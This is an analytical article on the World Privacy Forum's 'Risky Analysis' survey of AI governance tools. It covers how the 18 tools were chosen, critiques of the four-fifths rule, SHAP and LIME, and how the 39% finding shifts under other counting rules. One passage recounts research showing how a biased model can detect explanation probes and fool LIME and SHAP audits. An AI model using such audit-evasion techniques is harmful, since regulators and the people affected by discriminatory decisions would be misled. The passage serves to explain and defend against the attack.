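# The World Privacy Forum's "Risky Analysis" report on AI governance tools: method and findings

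## What the report is and how its authors chose the tools

*Risky Analysis*, by Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon, surveys AI governance tools, their term for the guides, questionnaires, procedures and software that governments and international organisations offer for checking AI systems. The World Privacy Forum, the US nonprofit research group where both work, published the report in December 2023. Its main finding is that 7 of the 18 tools they reviewed in detail mention, recommend or incorporate at least one of three measures that scholars have criticised. Two of these, SHAP and LIME, are methods for explaining a model's output. The third is a family of fairness measures based on the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for spotting discrimination in hiring. The strength of the finding depends a good deal on how Kaye and Dixon chose the 18 tools.

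### The World Privacy Forum and its reasons

Dixon founded the Forum in 2003 and is its executive director. The Forum studies privacy and the use of data in areas such as health care, identity systems and AI. Dixon also sat in the expert group that helped write the AI principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries. Kaye, the deputy director, is a former journalist and belongs to an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability. Both therefore have ties to the OECD, whose catalogue of tools they assess. "Risky Analysis" still counts that catalogue among the seven tools with flagged measures.

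Kaye and Dixon studied the tools used to check AI systems, rather than the systems themselves, because they see the tools as the "implementation layer", where officials and developers put principles such as fairness into practice. Many organisations can apply the same tool to many systems, so a fault in it spreads. In comments to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the World Privacy Forum added that the tools work in the background and had received little attention, which left few ways of testing them. In an interview, Hendrix's *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* (2024), Kaye said that a fairness measure that does not work fails to serve the policy behind it and can still give people false confidence.

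The Forum had studied a similar problem in *The Scoring of America* (Dixon and Gellman, 2014), which examined the scores that US businesses and public bodies used to predict how people would behave. The Los Angeles Times' *Data compilers’ secret scores have consumers pegged — fairly or not* (2014) gave examples from the study, including "churn scores", which predict when a customer will move to another bank or phone company, and a health risk score that Dixon called a proxy for how sick a person is. Credit scores, which date from the 1950s, were largely secret from consumers until 2000. By 2014 the law gave people some rights over them, but Dixon and Gellman found that most of the newer scores had no such protections.

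In 2023 Kaye and Dixon argued that unregulated consumer scores had become "analytical plumbing", running unseen inside business processes, and that AI governance tools were becoming the same. The parallel is only partial, because consumer scores rated people, usually in secret, whereas most of the governance tools in the survey are public documents about systems. In both cases, though, there is no general duty to show that the instrument measures what its users think it measures.

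### What counts as an AI governance tool

Kaye and Dixon define an AI governance tool as a "socio-technical" aid to "mapping, measuring, or managing" AI systems and their risks. It must also put trustworthy AI into practice. "Socio-technical" means that the tools deal with people and institutions as well as code. For "trustworthy AI", Kaye and Dixon refer to existing statements of principle, such as those of the OECD and UNESCO. The three verbs are also three of the four functions in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023 (the fourth is "govern").

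The definition excludes statutes, regulations and common law. Kaye (2024), in a summary also titled *Risky Analysis*, likewise separates the tools from formal legislation and describes them as the means of carrying out AI governance. But a tool can still be compulsory. The tools include Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that federal institutions must complete, and the standard bidding terms of ChileCompra, Chile's public procurement directorate. Kaye conceded to Hendrix that a bidding form is an unlikely thing to call a tool, but defended the choice by saying that such forms govern how agencies buy and use AI.

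From the items they had collected, the authors drew up a vocabulary of tool types:

- Practical guidance is general advice. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is an example.
- Self-assessment questions ask an organisation to examine its own system. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman publishes a checklist for agencies that automate administrative decisions; the guide containing it dates from 2007, and a 2019 update took account of AI.
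- A process framework lays out steps in order. The UK Information Commissioner's Office has a spreadsheet that follows an AI system from design to monitoring and gives a control for each area of risk.
- A technical framework sets out technical methods or tests. AI Verify, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, has 85 testable criteria.
- Technical code or software does part of the checking itself. The Veritas Initiative of the Monetary Authority of Singapore includes code for diagnosing the fairness and transparency of financial models.
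- A scoring or classification output turns answers into a number or a level. Canada's questionnaire does this.
- A catalogue collects other tools, as the OECD's does.

Canada's immigration department, for example, scored a system for sorting visitor applications. One question was whether the system would replace human decisions that require judgement or discretion. The department answered yes, which added four points, and the system was rated impact level 2, "moderate". The level determines which safeguards apply, such as peer review, bias testing or human intervention in the decision.

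Most of the tools combine several types. The authors finished their research on 31 October 2023 and settled the definition on 10 November, fitting it partly to what they had already found. For anyone who wants to repeat the exercise, this is a bigger problem than the mix of types, and a second team would do better to fix the definition first.

### How the authors collected the tools

Kaye told Hendrix that the work began around the end of April 2023. In the preliminary stage, Kaye and Dixon asked how widespread the tools are, where their publishers put them (geographically or online), who created them, what goals they have, and how far they meet those goals. To answer these questions, they sampled a limited set of tools across jurisdictions and organisations. They do not list their search terms or the places they looked, so readers cannot repeat the search, though they can check the tools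 they chose.

*Risky Analysis* answers some of its questions more firmly than others. The authors say that nobody can easily state how many tools exist. To assess whether tools meet their goals, they compared the documents with published research, and they report no trial of a tool on a working AI system. Kaye later wrote a paper on how tools are used in practice in Canada, Chile and Singapore, which she discusses in the Forum's podcast episode *What We Learn When We Put AI Governance Tools to Use*.

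The authors concentrated on national governments and multilateral bodies. Their guidance carries official authority and can become the norm in many countries at once, so a flaw in it is more serious. This focus excludes most state and city tools, but the authors did not apply it strictly. The eighteen in the sample include tools from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, the emirate of Dubai and a Ghanaian university.

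They also excluded corporate tools. This keeps the survey on what public bodies recommend, and one of Kaye's concerns in the interview was companies assessing their own work. But it also means the report cannot show whether public tools are better or worse than commercial ones. The exclusion did not remove companies entirely, because AI Verify's 2022 pilot included fairness software that IBM and Microsoft had originally developed, and the OECD catalogue links to auditing services that private firms sell.

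"Risky Analysis" orders the tools using M49, the United Nations standard for naming regions and countries. International organisations come first, then standards bodies and regional banks, then countries by region. This order favours no government and makes thin coverage easy to see. But it separates tools of the same kind, such as the self-scoring questionnaires of Canada and Dubai, so a comparison chart in an appendix groups them together.

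The authors reviewed scholarly work from 2017 to 2023 on fairness (whether a system treats groups equitably) and explainability (whether anyone can account for its outputs). These subjects fit the sample well, since all the tools they analysed address fairness and all but one address explainability. But many of the tools also deal with privacy, security or robustness, and the authors did not scrutinise the methods for those in the same way.

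The report also draws on interviews. It names fourteen people as sources, and the dated interviews run from March to November 2023. The sources include Elizabeth Kumar and Tim Miller, computer scientists who have criticised SHAP or LIME, but not the developers of either method. Cristina Pombo Rivera of the Inter-American Development Bank is both a source and one of the report's four reviewers, and she coordinates the programme behind one of the eighteen tools. People in such positions know how the tools came about, which documents rarely explain, but they also have a stake in them.

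The authors closed their sample on 31 October 2023 and made only minor updates afterward. It includes a catalogue of evaluations for large language models that Singapore released that same day, the only one of the eighteen tools devoted to such models. The sample consists mostly of guidance written for earlier kinds of AI.

### From more than thirty items to eighteen

Kaye and Dixon say that they reviewed more than 30 tools and "adjacent" items, and that 18 of them fully satisfied the definition. Appendix B of the report lists these:

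| Issuer | Tool | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Commonwealth Ombudsman | Automated Decision-making Better Practice Guide | Guidance, questions |
| Canada, federal government | Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Guidance, questions, scoring |
| Chile, ChileCompra | Standard Bidding Terms for Data Science and AI Projects | Guidance |
| Dubai, Digital Dubai | AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool | Guidance, questions, scoring |
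| Ghana, Kwame Nkrumah University | FACETS Framework | Guidance, questions, scoring |
| India, NITI Aayog (government policy body) | Responsible AI Approach Document, Part 1 | Guidance, questions |
| India, Tamil Nadu | Policy for Safe and Ethical AI | Guidance, questions, scoring |
| Inter-American Development Bank | fAIr LAC in a box | Catalogue |
| OECD | Catalogue of Tools and Metrics | Catalogue |
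| New Zealand, Ministry of Social Development | Model Development Lifecycle | Guidance, questions, scoring |
| Singapore, Infocomm Media Development Authority | AI Verify | Guidance, technical framework, software |
| Singapore, Monetary Authority | Veritas Initiative | Guidance, process, questions, code |
| Singapore, Infocomm Media Development Authority | Generative AI Evaluation Catalogue | Guidance |
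| UK, Information Commissioner's Office | AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit | Guidance, process, scoring |
| US, Government Accountability Office | AI Accountability Framework | Guidance, process, questions |
| US, General Services Administration | AI Governance Toolkit | Guidance, process, questions |
| US, White House | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Guidance |
| US, NIST | AI Risk Management Framework | Guidance, process, questions |

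The US and Singapore account for seven of the eighteen tools. None comes from the government of an EU member state. Apart from the two catalogues, only AI Verify and Veritas come with code, so most of the tools are documents that people read and fill in.

*AI Governance Tools*, a data set that the World Privacy Forum filed with NIST alongside its comments, includes the tools that the report left out. Of its 38 entries, 18 have a tool type, and those 18 match the list in Appendix B.

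Some of the other twenty are not tools. One is an African Development Bank grant programme for AI that handles customer complaints. Another is Masakhane, a research group in Kenya that builds datasets of African languages. Kaye and Dixon deliberately included such early efforts for geographic breadth. As a result, Africa has four entries in the data set, but only Ghana's is in the list of eighteen. Masakhane's work also shows a problem that no checklist can fix, since a system cannot serve speakers of a language for which good data does not exist. Because "more than 30" includes efforts that were never candidates for the eighteen, readers may mistake it for a pool of rival tools from which Kaye and Dixon picked the best. The early efforts do not distort the main finding, which is a share of the eighteen only.

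Other omissions are harder to understand. Japan's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* have no tool type, although they contain action targets and practical examples and the authors praise them as a unique contribution to AI governance tools. UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, which is designed to assess algorithms, has no tool type either. The UK government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques looks much like a catalogue, and leaving it out directly affects the count because some of its entries use SHAP.

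Maturity may have been a factor in the choice of tools, since the report describes its chart as a selection of "mature" ones. But Dubai's questionnaire was still in beta, and Tamil Nadu's policy proposes a scorecard without saying how to calculate the scores. The report doesn't give reasons for individual choices.

### The standards bodies

The same uncertainty applies to the organisations that write technical standards. Kaye and Dixon describe three: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the engineering association IEEE, and NIST. They class NIST as an international body, although it is a US agency, because it works closely with the OECD on AI terminology and related matters. They leave out regional bodies such as Europe's CENELEC. Only NIST, of the three, has a tool among the eighteen, the AI Risk Management Framework.

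The definition does not require this result, since it excludes laws but does not mention standards. A likely explanation is the way the authors recorded the entries. NIST's entry is a single named framework. ISO's covers a body of work, at the time about 20 standards, specifications and reports on AI, and IEEE's is a programme that gives free access to seven standards. Neither is a single tool that can be checked against the definition. Some of the individual standards would seem to qualify, though. For example, ISO has one on managing AI risk, and IEEE has one with detailed methods for measuring how transparent a system is. Being a collection does not rule out an entry either, because the OECD catalogue is a collection and counts as one tool.

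Anyone repeating the survey would have to decide whether to count a collection of tools as one item or count each tool in it. Either rule could be defended, but the choice would change the total used to calculate percentages.

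## The measures the authors looked for: the four-fifths rule, SHAP and LIME

The main finding also depends on which measures the authors searched the tools for. The World Privacy Forum criticizes the three measures in two "use cases", one on fairness and one on explainability. It objects to the four-fifths rule mostly because people apply it in the wrong places. For SHAP and LIME, it also questions whether the numbers mean what their users think.

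### The four-fifths rule in hiring

The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Guidelines tell employers how to check hiring tests and other ways of choosing staff. The rule compares each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who get the job, with the highest group's rate. A rate below 80% of the highest generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, also known as disparate impact, which means an unequal effect on different groups, whatever the employer intended.

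Suppose an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women. The ratio is 35/50, or 0.70, so the employer fails the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.80.

The ratio doesn't account for how many people applied. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.60, below the 0.80 needed to pass. But if the employer had chosen the eight people at random, a gap at least this wide, favoring either sex, would occur about 65% of the time. Hiring one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.80, which is enough to pass.

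If an employer hires 50% of 10,000 male applicants and 42% of 10,000 female applicants, the ratio of the rates is 0.84. The employer passes the four-fifths rule, although 800 fewer women than men got jobs. That gap is more than eleven times the standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The Guidelines state that a smaller difference can still amount to adverse impact and that a larger one may not. The World Privacy Forum reports that in June 2023 the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, called the rule "a check" for the start of an investigation.

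A test of statistical significance can't replace the ratio, because with enough applicants it detects trivial gaps. If two groups of 100,000 people have selection rates of 50% and 49.5%, the difference is statistically significant even though the ratio is 0.99. An investigator needs to know both how big a gap is and whether chance could explain it. The four-fifths rule is easy to defend as a quick screen because it requires only a few counts.

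### US law in late 2026

The four-fifths rule comes from agency guidance, but the ban on disparate impact is in a statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination. The Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that Title VII covers practices with unequal effects, and Congress wrote the doctrine into the Act in 1991. The rule and the ban have fared differently since 2025.

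The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, describes how a disparate-impact case proceeds. The person suing must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer loses if it has refused an equally effective alternative that would reduce the disparity.

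In the same opinion, dated 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. The Office argues that employers who face liability for unequal results alone will start to make decisions by race to avoid it. It would confine liability to practices that point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Its detailed objections are to the Guidelines' rules for validating a selection procedure (proving that it relates to job performance), not to the 80% threshold itself. Those rules list between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the method. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute.

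By then the EEOC had largely stopped enforcing the doctrine. In a September 2025 memo, it told its field offices to close their disparate-impact investigations by the end of that month, according to the law firm Seyfarth's review, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The agency's June 2026 enforcement plan, which Brooks, DeGroff and Scroggins (2026) summarise, rules out disparate-impact lawsuits. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also abandoned such cases.

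The agencies that adopted the Guidelines have been dropping them one at a time:

- The federal personnel office, OPM, removed them from its own hiring regulations. The law firm NT Lakis dates the change to 31 July 2026.
- The Labor Department's rules for federal contractors contained a copy, which Seyfarth identifies as part 60-3. OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* abolished that part with effect from 26 October 2026.
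- The EEOC planned a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the rescission went to the White House for review. That is the last reported step, so the EEOC's version appears to remain in force in early December.

The duty to keep selection records has its own official approval, which runs to June 2029 according to DirectEmployers (2026), but the EEOC also plans to propose ending the duty.

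Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue. The National Law Review says employers have lost the accepted method for defending a test, and leaves open whether courts will keep using the Guidelines' principles. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, defends the doctrine, arguing that the law rightly judges a machine that scores résumés by whether it measures what the job requires.

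### From guideline to code

Rescinding the Guidelines will not take the threshold out of software. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2015), in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, turned the rule into a formula that a program can apply to any data set with two groups and a yes-or-no outcome:

ratio = Pr(favourable outcome | disadvantaged group) ÷ Pr(favourable outcome | other group)

They set the threshold at 0.8. They also added a test and a "repair" that went beyond the Guidelines. They tested whether an algorithm could guess people's group from the other columns in the data, because a model can hardly produce very different rates for two groups that its inputs do not distinguish. The repair alters the inputs by giving the same new score to people who hold the same rank within their own groups. If the middle-ranked man has 80 on a test and the middle-ranked woman 70, both might get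 75. The order within each group stays the same, but the score no longer reveals the group. AI Fairness 360, an open-source collection of fairness software first developed by IBM, includes both the ratio and the repair.

One of the data sets in the 2015 paper came from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case about firefighters in New Haven. The city had thrown out a promotion exam because white candidates did better on it. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that this was itself racial discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable. The Office of Legal Counsel relies heavily on that case. An employer that ran the repair on real applicants' scores to remove disparate impact could face a similar charge, because the program changes scores according to group, and the 1991 Act forbids altering the results of employment tests by race or sex.

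Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact*, object that programmers took one part of disparate impact law and called it "disparate impact." In a legal case, the ratio opens an inquiry into whether the selection practice is related to the job and whether less discriminatory alternatives exist. Software reports the ratio as the final result, so a developer can treat a rule of thumb for when to investigate further as a target and stop investigating once it is met.

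The threshold also lacks its legal basis outside US hiring, and it can be unclear what counts as "selection". Suppose a benefits agency uses a model that flags 10% of one group and 2% of another for fraud checks. If "selection" means not being flagged, the rates are 90% and 98%. Their ratio is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold, even though people in the first group are five times as likely to be flagged.

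Checking only broad groups creates a further problem, which scholars call "fairness gerrymandering". Suppose 50 people apply from each of four groups, and an employer hires 40 Black men, 40 white women, 10 Black women and 10 white men. Each race and each sex has a selection rate of 50%, so the ratio is 1.00 for both race and sex, even though Black women are hired at a quarter of the rate of Black men.

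It is hard to tell how much harm this has done. The World Privacy Forum cites a 2019 study in which three of 18 vendors of algorithmic hiring assessments explicitly mentioned the rule, but concedes that nobody knows how many users understand where the 80% figure comes from. Much of the objection also no longer applies if a tool reports the ratio with the numbers behind it and leaves out the pass mark. A ratio of two rates describes a gap as well in a Chilean bank as in an American personnel office, but the 0.8 threshold does not transfer from one to the other.

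### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP, short for Shapley Additive exPlanations, assigns each input feature a share of a model's output. It rests on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Write v(S) for what a group of players S can achieve without the others, and n for the number of players. Player i's share is then

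φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves i out. Put more simply, the players enter a room one by one, each gets credit for whatever their arrival adds, and the formula averages that credit over every possible order of arrival.

For example, a model might approve a loan (1) if the applicant has both enough income and a good credit history, and refuse it (0) otherwise. Either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so whichever is added second is assigned the full increase to 1. Each feature is added second in one of the two possible orders, so its contribution averages 1/2.

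If a second column repeats the applicant's income, and either copy can satisfy the income test, the three columns can arrive in six orders. In four of them, an income column comes before credit history, so credit history completes the requirement and gets the full score for that order. Its overall score rises to 2/3 and the two income columns get 1/6 each, even though the model still approves and refuses the same people.

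*Problems with Shapley-Value-Based Explanations as Feature Importance Measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) made this kind of dependence a central objection. (Three of its four authors had also worked on the 2015 paper that turned the four-fifths rule into code.) The scores depend on which columns someone decides to count as players. They also depend on what it means for a feature to be absent, which someone must define because most models can't run with a missing value. One option is to infer the value from the remaining features, but then a column the model never uses can receive a share of the score because it is correlated with one the model does use. The other is to fill the gap with values from other people's records, but this can create impossible people, such as a six-year-old with a mortgage, and the explanation then depends on the model's output for them.

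In the duplicate-column example, the scores correctly measure how hard each column is to do without, because the model can use either copy of income if the other is removed but has no substitute for credit history. Anyone who wants to know how much income matters can treat its two columns as one player, which returns the scores for income and credit history to 1/2 each. Shapley also proved that his formula is the only one that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that interchangeable players get equal shares. Only the set-up of the game is arbitrary, and a careful analyst can report it.

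Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and it spread quickly. In one World Privacy Forum example, from a model of California house prices, the median income of an area scores +0.92 and the median age of its houses scores −0.22. The scores for all the features add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that area and its average prediction. The Forum also warns that the scores can take a lot of computation, because 20 features form more than a million possible groups. SHAP therefore often uses a sample of the groups, although fast exact methods exist for some models, such as those built from decision trees.

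The Forum is less precise when it attributes the misleading results of both SHAP and LIME to approximating complex models with simple linear ones. That explanation fits LIME well. SHAP's scores do add up like the terms of a linear model, but calculating them exactly doesn't involve approximating the complex model, and the loan example is misleading even though all its figures are exact.

People also misread the scores. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists work with a data set planted with common faults, then surveyed 197 more. The participants used either SHAP or a generalised additive model, whose workings can be charted directly. Many trusted the charts too readily, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some relied on the tools because the tools were popular. The World Privacy Forum cites this kind of evidence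 against SHAP, and elsewhere cites advice to use models that are interpretable from the start. But the participants had trouble with the interpretable model too, so switching to one would not by itself prevent misreading.

Readers can easily mistake a score for advice. Suppose an applicant is refused a loan after failing on both income and credit history. Compared with somebody who passes both tests, each failure again accounts for half of the refusal. If the applicant then finds a better-paid job, the model will still refuse the loan because of the credit history.

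### LIME and its random samples

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) builds a small model to imitate the large one near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). For tabular data such as loan applications, the procedure goes like this:

1. Pick the decision to explain, for example one refused application.
2. Generate random variations on it, with different incomes, ages and so on. The standard software makes 5,000 by default.
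3. Run the original model on all of them and record its answers.
4. Give more weight to variations that lie close to the real application.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the weighted answers. Its coefficients are the explanation.

A second run draws different variations, so the slope of the fitted line and the order of the features can change. But the runs may barely differ if the model behaves smoothly near the case and the sample is large, and an analyst can make them identical by fixing the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. The World Privacy Forum's claim that a repeated explanation "will be different" is therefore too strong.

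A fixed seed makes LIME's result repeatable, but it doesn't show whether a different random sample would give the same result. A better check is to run LIME with many seeds and see whether the main features stay the same. Even then, someone has to decide what counts as near for the weighting in step 4.

The artificial data also make deception possible. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, including Singh, one of LIME's inventors, showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They used records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German credit applicants. For each data set they built a biased model that decided by race or sex alone and a harmless one that used unrelated features. They then trained a detector to tell real records from the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate. The combined system used the biased model for records the detector classed as real and the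 harmless model for those it classed as artificial.

LIME mostly attributed the model's predictions to the harmless features and did not reveal the bias. The deception also worked on SHAP, though less well when the harmless model used two features instead of one.

This attack matters most when a company explains its own system to an outsider. It requires deliberate fraud, which a developer using SHAP to debug a model has no reason to commit. Auditors also have a simple defence, which is to count the system's actual decisions by race. The system has to discriminate against real people to benefit the cheat, so the count would immediately show a huge disparity. The four-fifths ratio, despite its faults, would therefore detect discrimination that LIME and SHAP had missed.

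### Research since the report

Criticism of SHAP and LIME has continued, and some critics now also propose fixes. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to models that identify people who have had a heart attack. The explanations depended heavily on the type of model and on how strongly the features were correlated. Correlated features, which are common in medical data, are a milder form of the duplicate-column problem.

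In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) address cases where even exact SHAP scores misrepresent which features matter. They keep Shapley's formula but change v, the measure of what each group of features achieves. The new v avoids the known bad cases. They also propose changes to existing software that remove some of the faults with little loss of speed. This supports the view that the problem comes from how people define v.

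Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2025) offer a more general defence in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. They regard an explanation as a statistic that summarises a complicated function and is useful to people who know what question it answers. They complain that researchers seldom state that question. On this view, a SHAP score is much like a correlation coefficient, which statisticians still use even though people often misread it. But statisticians learn the limits of correlation, while an official who finds SHAP named in a government guide may have had no such training.

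## Seven tools out of eighteen: how the figure was reached and how far it holds

Kaye and Dixon report their main finding, 7 tools of 18 (38.9%), as "more than 38%". Under their criterion, "mention, recommend, or incorporate", a government that publishes software running SHAP counts the same as one that names SHAP in passing. The meaning of the percentage therefore depends on what each of the seven documents contains.

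### How the authors searched for the measures

SHAP and LIME are easy to find, because documents call them by name. The four-fifths rule is harder. Only one of the 18 tools, Singapore's Veritas, appears to name it, so Kaye and Dixon also looked for software that builds on it. They flagged three packages:

- Aequitas, an open-source bias audit from the University of Chicago, rests on 2018 research that suggests the 80% benchmark for measuring disparity between groups.
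- AI Fairness 360 includes the repair from the 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues, under the name Disparate Impact Remover.
- BlackBoxAuditing takes its repair procedure from the same paper.

A tool that names any of these packages counts as flagged, even if it never refers to the rule. This catches cases that a text search for the rule would miss, and a developer who installs such a package may not know where its fairness measure comes from. But the packages depend on the rule to different degrees. Aequitas applies the 80% benchmark, while the repair in AI Fairness 360 requires no numerical threshold. AI Fairness 360 also offers methods unrelated to the rule, such as adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that a second model cannot predict people's group from its output.

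Kaye and Dixon did not follow such links consistently. Chile's document names the What-If Tool, a Google program for probing models, whose documentation includes an example with SHAP. The report describes this, but its results table lists only LIME for Chile. In the OECD catalogue, Kaye and Dixon did count Microsoft's InterpretML because it contains SHAP and LIME. Neither decision changes the total of seven, but a second team repeating the count would need a rule for how far to follow the links.

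### What the seven documents contain

AI Verify, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is the clearest case. Its software has a plugin that uses SHAP to show how features affect a model's predictions overall, so companies that run it get an explanation by a method that a public authority chose. The 2022 pilot version also included AI Fairness 360. The Authority warns users that passing its tests does not guarantee that a system is free of risk or bias.

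The Inter-American Development Bank comes close to this. Its kit, fAIr LAC in a box, has five parts, one of them a data science handbook for public agencies. The handbook presents SHAP as a way to explain deep neural networks and devotes a detailed workbook section to it. Another part, a case study of an audit of a clinical risk system called Laura, mentions Aequitas. The Bank also points out there that some techniques for measuring disparate impact ignore the social and cultural setting.

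Veritas is harder to classify. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Veritas Industry Consortium Assessment Methodologies for Responsible Use of AI* (2022) consists of five white papers, a checklist and an open-source toolkit that automates some fairness metrics. The method implements principles the Authority issued in 2018. Gradient Institute, which helped develop the method, writes in *Assessing AI fairness in finance* that those principles gave no guidance on which fairness measure to use. The 2022 white paper on fairness refers to the four-fifths rule and lists several software packages that use it, including Aequitas.

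The mention of SHAP and LIME comes from an earlier Veritas paper (2020). The consortium wrote there that firms could use either method, but that such techniques "may themselves introduce bias". It also wrote that every fairness measure has limitations and that choosing among them is an ethical question that depends on context. Kaye and Dixon give much the same warning, yet the paper counts towards the seven just as an uncritical recommendation would.

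Two documents only mention the explanation methods. ChileCompra's bidding terms list LIME as one possible explanation tool, alongside the What-If Tool and counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the model to decide differently. India's NITI Aayog briefly mentions SHAP and LIME on page 35 of its paper. This mention is probably not part of the paper's self-assessment questionnaire, since the items Kaye and Dixon quote from it are on pages 45 to 49.

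The weakest case is that of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out accountability practices for governance, data, performance and monitoring. It cites AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance on bringing principles such as fairness and safety into the use of AI. Kaye and Dixon report no mention of SHAP, LIME or the four-fifths rule in the framework. It counts as one of the seven because one algorithm in AI Fairness 360 is based on the 2015 paper. Even a reader who used that algorithm would not necessarily be misapplying the four-fifths rule, since regulators wrote the rule for hiring and a federal agency could have been checking a hiring system.

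The seventh tool is the OECD catalogue, with 15 flagged entries. The OECD neither runs the methods nor advises anyone to use them. The catalogue's pages carry a disclaimer that the OECD has not vetted or endorsed the tools and metrics they describe.

The decisions behind the seven tools were not all independent. The Inter-American Development Bank's innovation arm funded the Chilean project that led to ChileCompra's terms. The two Singapore tools are also connected. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim's *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI*, the Monetary Authority was working with the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the data protection commission to add the Veritas toolkit to the commission's own AI testing framework, which seems to have been the forerunner of AI Verify. If officials in one place pass their methods on to colleagues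 elsewhere, the finding is better evidence of how SHAP and LIME spread than of how many governments separately judged them sound.

### How the share moves

Each tool is worth 5.6 percentage points, so small changes in the counting rule shift the result a good deal.

| Counting rule | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any mention, including of named software (the published finding) | 7 of 18 | 39% |
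| Names SHAP or LIME | 6 of 18 | 33% |
| Any link to the four-fifths rule, including through software | 5 of 18 | 28% |
| Includes SHAP in software or a workbook | 2 of 18 | 11% |
| Names the four-fifths rule itself | 1 of 18 | 6% |
| Published rule, adding the UK portfolio of AI assurance techniques | 8 of 19 | 42% |
| Published rule, adding the UK portfolio, Japan's guidelines and UNESCO's assessment | 8 of 21 | 38% |
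| Published rule, among tools that name specific methods | 7 of 8 | 88% |

If only tools that name SHAP or LIME are counted, the figure falls from seven to six, because the GAO's tool drops out. A stricter test, which counts only tools that supply software or workbooks for running a flagged measure, leaves AI Verify and the Inter-American Development Bank's tool. Veritas also comes with code and might be a third, which would make the share 17%, but Kaye and Dixon do not say whether that code runs a flagged measure.

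Adding the UK portfolio raises the share because it includes entries such as a case study from chip maker Nvidia on using SHAP to explain credit-risk models. The British government states that including a case study is not an endorsement. But if the UK portfolio belongs in the sample, there is a similar case for including Japan's guidelines and UNESCO's impact assessment, and Kaye and Dixon report no flagged measure in either. Adding all three brings the share back to 38%.

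The last row of the table changes the result most. Many of the eighteen tools name no method at all. Ghana's FACETS questionnaire, for instance, has a question on whether a decision report includes the explanation for a prediction. A developer could produce that explanation with SHAP and truthfully answer yes, and FACETS would still not count as flagged. Apart from the seven, the comparison chart in Appendix B appears to list only Singapore's generative AI catalogue as naming specific metrics, code or software. On that reading, nearly every public body that named such specifics in 2023 included at least one criticised measure. This is arguably more important than the 39%, although a large catalogue like the OECD's could hardly avoid listing such popular methods.

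It also means that an unflagged tool is not necessarily a better one. Singapore's generative AI catalogue is not among the seven, but Kaye and Dixon did not search the literature for faults in the tests it recommends, such as TruthfulQA, which measures whether a language model answers questions truthfully.

There is a reasonable case for counting mentions, since a developer who has to explain a model and finds a single method named in an official guide may simply install it. A mention's influence also depends on the kind of document it appears in. ChileCompra mentions LIME only briefly, but it does so in the terms on which vendors bid for government contracts, whereas companies use AI Verify voluntarily. A ranking that puts working code at the top and mentions at the bottom would not account for this difference.

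The harder problem is that a mention rule also counts criticism. Open Loop, a policy programme led by Meta, worked with Singapore's authorities on a 2022 report that lists several drawbacks of SHAP. Kaye and Dixon reviewed the programme but did not class it as a governance tool. If they had, their rule would have counted its criticism of SHAP as a flagged mention. A second team could avoid this by recording whether each tool runs, recommends or names the measure, and whether it includes a warning.

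### Figures that do not agree

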